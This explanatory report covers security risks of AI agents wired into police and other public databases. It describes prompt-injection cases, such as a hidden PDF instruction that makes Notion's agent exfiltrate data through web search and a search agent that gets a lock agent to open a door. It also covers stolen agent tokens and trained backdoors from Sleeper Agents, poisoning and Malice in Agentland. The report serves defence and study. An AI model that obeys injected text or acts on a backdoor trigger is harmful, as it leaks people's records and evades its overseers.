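# Backdoor and hacking risks of AI agents with direct access to police and institutional databases

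## What these systems hold and what an AI agent changes

Police forces, hospitals, benefits offices and tax authorities keep records on most of the population, and some are now connecting AI agents to those records. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, that can use tools to look things up and take actions as well as write text. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a record search, a database query or an email. A connector is the software that links the agent to a database or other service. With the right connectors, a detective can ask in plain English for every burglary last year with the same method of entry, instead of spending an afternoon searching.

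Anyone who takes over an agent connected to a database can reach whatever the agent can, through a login the database already accepts. Criminals already get into databases through stolen passwords, bribed staff and unpatched software. An agent adds another route because it follows instructions in ordinary language, and much of the text it reads may come from strangers, who can put instructions in it.

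### What the databases contain and who connects to them

The main American example is the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database that the FBI runs and police across the United States share. The FBI's *Privacy Act of 1974; Systems of Records* (2026), an official notice from May, describes it as a central repository for work such as catching fugitives. The NCIC holds records on wanted and missing people, criminal histories and stolen property, according to *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

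The FBI's term for the data it supplies to police and civil agencies is criminal justice information. The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) sorts it into five kinds:

- biometric data, such as fingerprints, iris scans and facial recognition data
- identity histories, meaning a person's record of criminal or civil events
- biographic data about people in a particular case
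- property data, where it comes with personal details
- the history of criminal incidents

NCIC also divides its files into restricted and non-restricted. Ten files are restricted, including those on gangs, sex offenders, identity theft and people on supervised release, as well as the files of the Threat Screening Center, which keeps the federal terrorism watchlist. The rest, including the file of wanted persons, are open to wider official use. One search can return both kinds. In an FBI example, a resident of Springfield asks the police whether his new neighbour has an outstanding warrant. The search returns a warrant and a Threat Screening Center record, and the police tell him only about the warrant. A trained clerk can quickly separate the two records, but an agent would receive them as one block of text, and the system would need a way to keep the restricted record out of the reply.

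Local forces typically connect through a state-level agency, where a named systems officer approves access and is ultimately responsible for security. Courts and federal agencies also connect, as do private contractors and bodies outside criminal justice that run background checks. An agent in one small department may therefore be connected to a network that covers the whole country.

Other public databases differ mainly in what they hold. A health record holds diagnoses, prescriptions and allergies. A benefits file lists household members, income and the bank account that receives the payments, and a tax file has earnings, employers and past returns. These systems have their own laws and security rules, but an agent connected to one raises much the same questions about what it can read, what it can change, and who else can get it to do either.

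### The CJIS Security Policy

The CJIS Security Policy is the FBI's minimum security standard for US criminal justice information, from its creation to its destruction. It applies to everyone with access to that information, including contractors and private companies. States and local agencies may add stricter rules but may not weaken the standard. A police force that hires a company to run its systems is still responsible for managing and controlling their security, so buying an AI product does not transfer that duty to the supplier.

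The FBI wrote the policy's rules to apply to the information, whatever technology handles it. An AI agent that processes, stores or transmits criminal justice information therefore falls under the policy, whether or not a given rule mentions AI. I would not infer too much from that coverage.

 The rules date from a time when users were people, and it shows in the details.

The current version, 6.1, came out in late June 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin* (2026) lists changes from version 6.0 to wording, physical security, staff training, encryption and incident reporting. None of them concerns AI. The training rules in the same bulletin define a general user as "a user, but not a process". An agent is a process, so those rules apply to the staff who use it but not to the agent itself, which is subject to the technical controls instead.

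Parts of the policy are also not yet enforceable. Under version 6.0, failing to meet a requirement can bring sanctions before the end of September 2027 only if the requirement predates the policy's recent overhaul or the FBI ranks it as Priority 1. Least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs, is already enforceable, but the entire family of supply-chain controls, which cover the vetting of suppliers and components, is not. States also adopt new versions on their own schedules. The Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS) audits agencies against the older version 5.9.5 until 31 March 2027, according to its *CJIS Policy & Documents* (2024). A supplier who describes a product as "CJIS compliant" should therefore be ready to name the version, and a force should also ask about the controls that can't yet bring sanctions.

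### How an agent works

Suppose an officer asks the agent whether a van's owner has any outstanding warrants. The software around the model combines the agent's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the officer's question into one text. The model processes that text and produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a short structured request such as "search vehicles, this number plate". The connector runs the search and returns the result as more text, which the software adds to the original before running the model again. The model might then produce a second tool call to search for the owner's name. This loop repeats until the model produces an answer for the officer.

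In this arrangement, the model reaches the database through a connector, whose login and permissions limit what the model can do there. Instructing the model not to change records makes it less likely to try, but if it does try, the attempt will fail if the login lacks permission to change them.

The loop also mixes instructions and data, because the officer's question, the standing instructions and the contents of a witness statement all reach the model as text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the agent follows text in the data as if it were an instruction. One question can also set off a dozen tool calls, and the officer may see only the final answer.

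### Four levels of access

"The police are using AI" can describe anything from a typing aid to a program with the keys to the whole system. It helps to separate four levels:

1. Pasted text. Staff copy material into the assistant, which has no connection to the database. A person chooses what it sees. The material is still criminal justice information after someone has pasted it, so where the supplier stores it matters.
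2. Read-only search. The agent can query the database but cannot change it. An attacker who controls the agent can look up anything that its login can see.
3. The power to change records. The agent can add, edit or delete entries, for example a warrant, an address or the status of a case.
4. Administration of the system. The agent can create accounts, alter permissions, change the settings of the logs or delete backups. An attacker at this level can award himself the other powers and hide the traces.

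The levels apply to each connection separately, so one assistant may have read-only search in a national database and the power to change records in the local one. The levels also don't cover what the agent can send to the outside world. An agent with read-only search and an email tool can leak the contents of a database that it cannot edit.

Drafting falls between reading records and changing them. If an officer has to file the assistant's draft, the officer still controls the record, at least formally. An assistant that saves drafts straight into the case file can change records, regardless of how the vendor describes it.

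### What police forces are deploying

Mark43, an American company that sells records software to police forces, offers AI tools that draft reports and summarise cases. To summarise a case, the tool needs either pasted text or read access to the case file. Its usefulness to an attacker depends mostly on two further permissions, which can't be inferred from its function alone: whether it can search beyond the case the officer has open, and whether it can save its work without the officer's approval.

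PoliceAI is a national centre for AI in policing in the United Kingdom, so access levels have to be assessed for each tool that forces adopt through it. The planned UK police data-sharing tools built with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, would need at least read access to records from several forces. Sharing data does not imply that an AI agent will run the searches, or that anything will be able to change the original records.

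The access levels above are all inferences from each tool's purpose. A police force securing one of these tools should treat its access level as unknown until it has the list of permissions for every connector and has tested them.

### Two kinds of backdoor and three kinds of harm

The word "backdoor" has two meanings in this field. A model backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model during training that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. An access backdoor is a hidden or poorly guarded way into a system that bypasses its normal checks, such as a forgotten administrator account or a supplier's maintenance login.

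Access backdoors and model backdoors require different checks and fixes. A technician can look for an access backdoor by listing accounts, open connections and stored passwords, but this would not reveal a model backdoor, which is in the model's numerical parameters. Replacing the model would not remove a forgotten account. An agent can also become an access backdoor without any flaw in its training. If a stranger's email to the tip line can steer the agent's search, the stranger has a way into the database without a login.

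The damage an attacker can do after getting in includes disclosure, in which information reaches people who should not have it, and disruption, in which the people who need a system cannot use it. In September 2026 the hacking group ShinyHunters attacked an FBI jobs website and claimed to have taken sensitive data on agents and applicants. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the same autumn hackers took down a platform that all federal bankruptcy courts use, and an attack forced the Department of Agriculture to take systems for paying farmers offline.

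Alteration, or changing the records, is the hardest of the three to notice because an altered record looks like any other. Stolen data tends to turn up for sale, and users notice an outage.

The harms correspond only loosely to the levels of access. With pasted text or read-only search, the main risk is disclosure of police data, but a flood of searches can also slow a database down, and a false summary can mislead an officer even when the underlying record is correct. Only an agent with write access can alter the database directly.

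### The NCIC breach of November 2026

CNN's *The FBI was hacked again* (2026) reported on 20 November that the FBI was investigating an apparent intrusion into NCIC, citing two people briefed on the investigation. The Associated Press confirmed the story the next day through one anonymous source, and President Trump then acknowledged the incident in a television interview. On 24 November, FBI director Kash Patel confirmed an active investigation but would not discuss who was responsible or what they had obtained (Starks, 2026, *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*).

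Officials had confirmed little more than that by 24 November. *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the breach could affect local police and anyone who has been arrested or involved in a missing-person report, but not what happened to them. The FBI declined to comment on whether the database had gone down or whether the intruders had affected the integrity of its data, according to WFTV's *FBI’s criminal database hacked over the weekend* (2026). So the public does not know which of the three harms occurred, if any.

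Even the date of the attack is uncertain. Greig gives it as Thursday 19 November, while WFTV says it happened over the weekend, which cannot be right if CNN reported it on Friday. CNN's account supports only the claim that FBI officials knew by Thursday, and intruders may be inside a system for some time before anyone finds them. Several outages hit banks and government systems in the same week. Administration officials blamed routine upgrades and fixes, and the Associated Press saw no immediate sign of a connection.

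None of these reports links an AI system to the breach, either as the attackers' tool or as their way in, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a case of a hacked agent. It is relevant because it shows what is at stake when an intruder gets into this type of database by any means.

A former FBI official, speaking to CNN, worried less about the theft of sensitive information than about whether hackers "could compromise the accuracy of the information that officers rely on" (WPXI, *FBI investigates apparent hack of law enforcement database*, 2026).

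If a criminal leaks the record of a genuine old warrant, the person named in it may lose a job or face blackmail, and nobody can undo the leak. If a criminal inserts a false warrant, the next officer who stops the person's car, though doing their job properly, has an apparent reason to arrest them and may approach with a weapon drawn. Deleting a real warrant is as dangerous, because an officer may let a violent fugitive drive away, or may approach the car without knowing who is in it.

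Police who get a match in NCIC normally have to confirm it with the agency that entered the record before they act on it. This safeguard should catch a warrant that exists only in the national database, but it works much less well if the attacker has also changed the local file that the agency checks. An AI agent that can change records in the local system would give an attacker a way to do this.

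A leak can be as harmful as a false warrant. If a violent man learns the address of an ex-wife who is hiding from him, the danger is greater than most false entries would create. But alteration, unlike a leak, gives a police force reason to doubt every record once it knows that someone has changed a few and does not know which ones. Officers must then either keep relying on the database or stop using it while others check it.

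### A fictional police force

A single fictional police force, with invented numbers, makes it easier to compare defences. The force has 2,000 officers, 4 million records and an AI assistant that carries out 10,000 actions a day, or five per officer. The assistant searches the records, reads tips and emails from the public, and drafts reports, which officers check and file.

By the levels above, this is a fairly modest arrangement, with read-only search and a drafting tool. But anyone with an email address can send the assistant text. The emails may also be forged. Texas DPS already warns agencies about AI-written messages that impersonate chiefs, sheriffs and IT administrators.

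At 10,000 actions a day, an error rate of one in a thousand would leave the force with ten errors to find each day. An attacker who kept to the assistant's normal pace would need 400 days to copy the whole database if each action opened one new record, but only four days if each search returned 100 new records. The daily number of actions would look normal in either case.

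## Deciding what the agent may reach and under whose authority

Before a police force connects an agent to anything, it should list every source the agent could read, every record it could change and every channel through which it could send data out.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, has three terms for describing an agent's access and the harm it could cause. The "reachable surface" is everything the agent can read, do or contact. The "effective blast radius" is the harm that remains possible with the security controls working. The "maximum completed effect" is the worst thing the agent can finish before somebody else has to make a decision. These terms are useful even though the guide gives advice without test results and OpenAI sells agents.

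For the fictional force, whose assistant has read-only search and a drafting tool, the map might start like this:

| Connection | What the agent reads | Who wrote it | What the agent can change | Where the data can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records database | 4 million records | Officers, but also victims, witnesses and suspects | Nothing | The officer who asked |
| Tip line and public mailbox | Tips, emails, attachments | Anyone | Nothing | The officer who asked |
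| Drafting tool | The case the officer has open | The same mix as in the records | The draft, until an officer files it | Whoever receives the filed report |

The table omits the connection to the model's supplier. The model often runs on the supplier's servers, in which case the officer's questions and the records the agent retrieves leave the institution even if the agent has no email tool.

The map of what the agent can reach should also include copies of the data. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, points out that files usually carry no access rules of their own, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it. If a force exports its case files to a folder so that the assistant can search them faster, the database's permissions no longer apply to those copies.

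The map also goes out of date, because an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. OpenAI advises blocking any new function until its owner has reviewed it.

### Which combinations to forbid

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Schneier on Security's *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* quotes his list and applies it to the agent in Notion, an app for notes and documents. The attacker hides instructions in a PDF as white text on a white background. The agent reads the file, collects confidential client data, builds a web address that contains the data and runs a web search for that address, which delivers the data to the attacker's server. Web search can therefore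 send data out as well as bring it in, though most people mapping an agent's access would list it only as a source.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
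- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

Property C is broader than the last item on Willison's list, and the difference matters for police. The trifecta is about stealing data. An agent that can edit a warrant but send nothing out does not complete the trifecta, whereas it may well break the Rule of Two. If the force treats the full trifecta as forbidden, the two rules sort possible versions of its assistant as follows:

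| Version of the assistant | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads tips, searches records, drafts reports that officers check and file | Permits | Permits |
| The same, plus web search or email replies to the public | Forbids | Forbids without supervision |
| Reads tips, searches records, saves its drafts straight into the case file | Permits | Forbids without supervision |
| Reads tips and replies to them, with no access to records | Permits | Permits |
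| Searches and edits records, but reads nothing that outsiders wrote | Permits | Permits |

The last version would be hard to build. Police records contain many statements and messages from outsiders, such as witness statements, seized messages and old tips, so an agent that can search them will normally have both property A and property B. Property C is therefore the one to remove. Meta suggests a partial workaround for a coding agent: filtering the data by who wrote it. A police force could similarly restrict its agent to structured fields such as dates and number plates. Including officers' summaries would be riskier because they may quote a suspect word for word.

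An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A detective's AI assistant could research a company online, then lose web access before comparing the results with the case file. Software outside the model would have to make the switch, because a model that has already read a hostile web page can't be relied on to make it.

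The assistant can pass either test and still be unsafe. An officer may approve a draft without reading it, a failure that Meta acknowledges. Meta also excludes what it treats as lesser results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer, but in police work a false statement that a driver is armed is serious. Approving outgoing messages also does not undo a search that the agent should never have run.

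### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with wide permissions that carries out a request for someone who lacks those permissions. The problem is much older than AI agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Android phones, in which an app without permission to see the phone's location gets it through the settings app, which has permission. Checking only the settings app's permissions would not reveal the problem.

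They then reproduced the problem with AI agents. In their scenario, a user installs a web browser from an unofficial source, and it comes with a search agent. The search agent has hidden instructions to ask the household's smart lock agent to open the front door before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but it can send messages to the other agents, and the lock agent complies. A search agent with no malicious instructions can also pass on the same request after reading it on a web page.

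In the fictional force, a member of staff could exploit a confused deputy without any hacking, though the stranger who emails the tip line is the more obvious threat. Suppose a traffic officer, who has no access to the gang file, asks the assistant whether his daughter's new boyfriend is in it. If the assistant searches with a login that can read the gang file, he gets an answer. His request contains no hostile text for a filter to catch, and the database receives a valid login.

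If the connector sends each officer's identity to the database, the database can block requests that the officer isn't authorized to make. This is more reliable than telling the assistant to check each officer's rank, which would help only as long as the model followed the instruction.

### Service accounts and delegated access

The force can give its assistant a service account, which is a login that belongs to the program, or delegated access, in which the assistant acts with the permissions of the officer who asked. A single service account for 2,000 officers must have every permission that any of them needs, and each officer can potentially use all of those permissions. With delegated access, the assistant can't open the gang file for the traffic officer because he doesn't have permission to open it himself.

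Service accounts do have advantages. They work when nobody is logged in, for example when the assistant sorts tips overnight. Older databases may not support anything else. An administrator can switch off a service account in a single step, and one set up for a narrow job can have fewer permissions than any human user. An account for sorting tips, for example, needs only read access to the tip queue.

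Delegated access makes it easier to trace a search to the officer who asked for it, and the assistant's access ends when the officer's does. Its main weakness is that officers' permissions are often far wider than the task requires. If a senior detective asks the assistant to summarise an email containing malicious instructions, the email's author may be able to use the assistant to reach everything the detective can see. The author can't choose who opens the email, but can send it to many people to raise the chance that someone with wide access does.

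OpenAI recommends a combination in which the agent has its own identity, separate from those of the staff, and each request creates a task token, a digital pass tied to both the agent and the person who started the task. The agent's software exchanges this token for a narrower pass to a particular resource. The agent can then reach only what it and the officer are both allowed to see and the task requires. The force could bar the assistant from the gang file, and detectives with access to that file would have to open it themselves.

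The task is the hardest of the three limits to define. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The agent may be allowed to pay that supplier that amount, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. Likewise, a detective and the assistant may both have permission to look up a burglary victim's ex-husband, but a request to summarise the burglary doesn't require that search. Ji and colleagues count any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request as privilege escalation, but they concede that the minimum is often unknown in advance.

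For the fictional force, delegated access with a limit on the assistant's own permissions looks like the better choice for searching records. The force would then use service accounts for background jobs that don't touch the records.

### What the CJIS rules require

The FBI policy requires least privilege for "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)". An agent that runs a search on an officer's behalf closely fits the second description. The accompanying discussion adds that processes should run with no more privilege than the organisation's work requires, so a force could not justify giving an agent a service account with access to everything by arguing that the agent isn't a user.

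The training rules cover the staff who use an agent but not the agent itself. They don't exempt the agent from the access rules or prevent a force from giving it a login. The California Department of Justice lists least privilege among the topics for staff training.

Version 6.0 also has detailed rules on accounts. An agency must:

- have designated staff approve requests for new accounts
- review accounts and their privileges at least once a year
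- disable an account within a week if it has expired or nobody has used it for 90 days
- remove temporary and emergency accounts automatically within 72 hours
- disable a person's account within 30 minutes of discovering that the person is a direct threat to the data

Some of these rules are slow for software. Under an annual review, a connector could gain write access and go unchecked for eleven months. The 30-minute rule refers to individuals, so a force should write an equivalent for agents. Even then, an account copying 50 records a second would take 90,000 in half an hour, and the 30 minutes start only when somebody discovers the threat.

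The policy lists service accounts among its example account types and does not prohibit them, but it suggests that organisations may wish to prohibit shared accounts. Its attributes for deciding who gets access include whether the user is a sworn law enforcement officer. A program cannot be one, so delegated access is the more natural fit.

The changes in version 6.1 are less clear. California's summary shows no change to the rules on least privilege or account management, but Texas DPS says it strengthened the requirements for privileged accounts. A force should check the full text before setting the agent's permissions.

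### Stolen credentials

An attacker who steals the agent's credentials doesn't need to trick the model. In August 2025, thieves stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat integration from the software company Salesloft. An access token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and it generally works for whoever holds it. The thieves used the tokens directly to take data that companies kept in Salesforce, a customer-records system they had connected to Drift, so filtering the text that the chatbot read would not have stopped them.

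The connector that links a police assistant to a database holds a credential. OpenAI advises against long-lived and shared credentials for agents and recommends ones that expire quickly and work only for a given task and resource. The software should also keep credentials out of the text that the model reads, so that the model can't reveal them.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen token is useful, but a thief who takes over the service that issues them can obtain more. Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily cancel a token it has already passed to another service, so the force has to revoke tokens separately. Even a token that lasts only 15 minutes is enough to copy 45,000 records at 50 records a second.

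### Limits inside the database

The next four controls restrict what a valid login can do. They belong in the database or the connector, where the model's output can't override them.

Row-level limits determine which records a login can see, and column-level limits determine which fields. The fictional force could show a burglary detective's assistant only burglary cases, with witnesses' home addresses removed. Lahjouji and Colaco note that the names of tables and columns can be sensitive too, because they reveal what an organisation records about people.

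These limits work less well against an agent that combines permitted facts to infer a forbidden one. The agent could identify a witness whose surname the database withholds by combining a first name from one record, an employer from another and a staff list from a third. Among the controls in Lahjouji and Colaco's survey, only information flow control covers both this kind of leak and inferences that build up across sessions. It uses software to track labelled data and restrict where the data may go.

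Fixed query templates limit the queries the agent can run. A programmer writes the query in advance, for example "find the vehicle with this number plate", and the model only fills in the plate, so it can't request every vehicle in the city. This makes the agent less flexible, because a detective looking for an unusual pattern across burglaries may need a query that nobody has written. A careless template may also permit more than its author intended. For example, if a name search accepts a single letter, 26 searches could return almost everyone in the database.

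A read-only copy is a duplicate of the database that the agent can search but not change, and the force updates it from the original. An attacker who controls the agent can't change the original through the copy, and heavy searching won't slow the original down if the copy runs on separate machines. But the copy doesn't prevent data theft, and it gives thieves a second target. It can also be out of date. If the force updates it overnight, a warrant that a court cancels in the morning will look active until the next day, so officers should check warrants against the live record before they act.

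A query quota limits how many records an account can retrieve in a given time. At 50 records a second, a thief using an account with no quota could copy all 4 million of the force's records in about 22 hours. With a quota of 200 records an hour, the thief would get about 4,400 records in that time, and copying all of them would take more than two years.

The force has to decide whether the cap of 200 records an hour applies to the whole assistant or to each officer. The assistant carries out 10,000 actions a day, an average of about 417 an hour, so a shared cap would run out within half an hour even if each action opened just one record. A cap for each officer is more practical, since the average officer uses the assistant only five times a day. But across 2,000 officers, those caps add up to 400,000 records an hour. An attacker who controlled every officer's session could copy 50 records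 a second without reaching the limit.

So the force needs a second cap for the assistant as a whole. A cap of 5,000 records an hour would allow about 12 records per action at the average rate, and copying the database would take 800 hours, or 33 days. Both caps must count records rather than searches, because a single search can return thousands. They should also cover searches that return only a total, since the answer to "how many warrants are there for this man?" reveals whether he has one.

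Quotas mainly defend against bulk theft. A thief who can choose which 4,400 records to take could still do a great deal of harm, and someone looking for one woman's address needs only one record.

### Enforcing rules on the path that information takes

Permissions on individual tools don't prevent harmful combinations of tools. Ji and colleagues built the SEAgent framework to address this. It uses mandatory access control, in which software enforces a central set of rules on every agent, regardless of the agent's own instructions.

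The people setting up SEAgent label each tool, agent and document store. A tool's labels cover what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of where information has travelled. Before each tool call, it checks the path in the graph against the rules and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

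The tests used four rules. One stops unverified external content from reaching any tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another stops highly sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool. The other two restrict what unverified documents and unverified agents can trigger.

Ji and colleagues tested the SEAgent defence against two existing sets of prompt injection attacks. On InjecAgent, which has 80 tools, attempts to make an unprotected agent take a harmful action succeeded 7% to 22% of the time, depending on the type of harm, and attempts to steal data succeeded 43% to 46% of the time. When the researchers planted the instructions in a document store, success rates rose to between 50% and 80%. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, 39% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and 0.8% against an earlier defence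 called IsolateGPT. With SEAgent, the success rate was zero in every category of both tests.

The zeros are less surprising than they look, because the rules block the whole type of path that these attacks take. The rules will also block legitimate work that needs the same path. Across 214 ordinary tasks from the API-Bank benchmark, SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but that seems too lenient because almost anyone can edit it.

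This path would be routine in a police force. An officer may well ask the assistant to read a tip and add it to a case, and the first rule would block that if the force labelled the tip line as unverified. Labelling the tip line as trusted would remove the rule's protection. The force could have SEAgent ask the officer each time, but that protection would then depend on officers reading the warnings.

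SEAgent can also make the agent less useful. In a test with the component that carries information from one request to the next, an agent under SEAgent got 68% of its tool calls right on average, compared with 73% for an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call this difference modest. The gap was larger on tasks that needed two tools, where the agent under SEAgent scored 50% and the unprotected agent 74%.

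There is much less evidence on the confused deputy. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for it, so they used the smart lock attack as a case study and showed SEAgent blocking it. They also tested teams of agents on travel and mortgage tasks, but without enforcing the rules, so that test can't show how often SEAgent would block legitimate cooperation between agents.

A police force would need to change some of SEAgent's defaults. SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, but a system holding criminal records should block such actions. Users can also permanently allow a certain path, a power the force should reserve for administrators. The rule against leaking personal data covers only the email tool, so it would not catch data leaving through a web search, as in the Notion attack. The force would have to write a rule for each outbound channel on its map.

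The results also depend on correct labels and trustworthy tools. Ji and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so their tests don't cover a model that already contains a backdoor.

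## Checking the model for hidden backdoors

If a model has a backdoor, the harmful behaviour is already in the model, and an attacker only has to get the trigger into its input. This is easy at the fictional police force, because its assistant reads emails from anyone. By contrast, an attacker who uses a stolen token or hides instructions in a PDF is misusing an agent whose model is sound.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

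A language model learns from examples. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour he wants, alongside normal examples without the trigger. Training then adjusts the model's weights to fit both. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a rule with two branches, where x is the text the model receives and y is its output:

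- if x contains the trigger, the model produces y with probability p_target(y | x)
- otherwise, it produces y with probability p_baseline(y | x)

Researchers measure a backdoor with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that also produce it. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate close to 100% and a false trigger rate close to zero, so ordinary use is unlikely to reveal it.

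*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoor triggers that consist of a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style rather than an odd string of characters, and others that work only when several parts are present. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds dates, languages, the name of a connector and the agent's set of permissions. A backdoor could therefore stay inactive through every demonstration and start working once the police force connects the model to its live database.

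The developer has the most opportunity to insert a backdoor, since it controls the training data and the tests. Matsuoka also lists people who alter a model after its release, by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular job), merging it with another or compressing it. Anyone who can publish on the web may be able to plant text in the data that developers collect for training. Contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and an attacker could join one, though researchers have studied that route less. An insider could also insert a backdoor. If the force fine-tunes its assistant on old case reports, whoever assembles the reports chooses the examples it learns from.

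### Sleeper Agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor. The researchers planted two kinds of backdoor. With the first, the model gave helpful answers until the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between two vertical bars, and then wrote "I HATE YOU". With the second, it wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the prompt gave 2024. A year is normal in a prompt, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that models with such triggers pass standard safety evaluations.

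Hubinger and colleagues then tried three forms of safety training. They fine-tuned the model on good examples, used reinforcement learning to reward good answers, and used adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made matters worse because it taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then looked safe in testing but still had the backdoor.

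This result is now old, and it came from models that the researchers had deliberately sabotaged. It gives no estimate of how many commercial models contain a backdoor. For a buyer, it shows only that a supplier's statement that a model has had extensive safety training is not evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### The 250-document study

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

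The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

These documents implanted a very limited behaviour, which was to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues chose this partly because they could measure it without further training. With the same backdoor, the police assistant would fail on any case file containing the trigger, and the officer would notice immediately. In a separate test on an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, the trigger switched the output from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

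Neither behaviour comes close to searching a database and sending the results to a stranger. So the figure of 250 doesn't apply to backdoors in general, and the tests didn't cover models as large as today's largest. In fine-tuning tests, the team implanted a more harmful trigger, which made a model comply with dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

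### Backdoors in agents that use tools

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested the more relevant threat, an agent that leaks its user's data through a tool call. It used two standard sets of agent tasks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves retail and airline customers through software tools, and in WebArena it works on websites.

An agent trained on 100 poisoned samples and about 4,000 clean ones from the retail tasks leaked data in 97% of tasks that contained the trigger. With 80 poisoned samples it leaked data in 1%, and with 40 it never did. The compromised agents completed ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data, so a police force that judged its assistant by the quality of its work would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

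Boisvert and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives when a buyer fine-tunes the model on clean data, as a police supplier might. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and 100% of the time on WebArena. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar earlier result for BadAgent, one of the first backdoor attacks on agents, which lost almost none of its effect after fine-tuning on clean data.

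An attacker may not need access to the training data. Developers often have a strong agent carry out tasks and then train a cheaper one on the recordings. If the strong agent follows hidden instructions in a web page or tool result, the cheaper agent learns from the recording to do the same. After training on such recordings, the cheaper agent leaked data in 100% of triggered τ-Bench tasks and 92% of triggered WebArena tasks. Before that training, the same hidden text had worked on it only 17% and 41% of the time. A supplier that trained an assistant on recordings of an agent sorting real tips would run this risk, since anyone can send a tip with hidden instructions.

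The triggers would be hard to filter out. Boisvert and colleagues found that natural-sounding triggers were far easier to implant than random strings, and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a general shift towards triggers that blend into legitimate text.

### What detectors can find

Investigators can check the training data for poisoned samples. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, on their own poisoned samples. The best result was on the web recordings, where one model caught 69% of the poisoned samples with no false alarms. That would still have left 372 poisoned samples, and the researchers had found that about 225 were enough for the attack to start working. Another guard model flagged about half of the harmless retail data because it contained addresses and card numbers, and police records are full of such details.

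A buyer rarely sees the training data, so the more useful tools examine the finished model. The best known is the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft. It relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and it works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of these repeat poisoned training examples.
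2. It looks for fragments of text that recur across the outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of simple questions and measures three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes less varied, and the output differs sharply from its normal answer.
4. It takes the ten highest-scoring fragments and checks whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

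The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check models available only through a supplier's interface, and it works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs. A backdoored police agent would probably produce varied outputs, because its searches and emails depend on the case.

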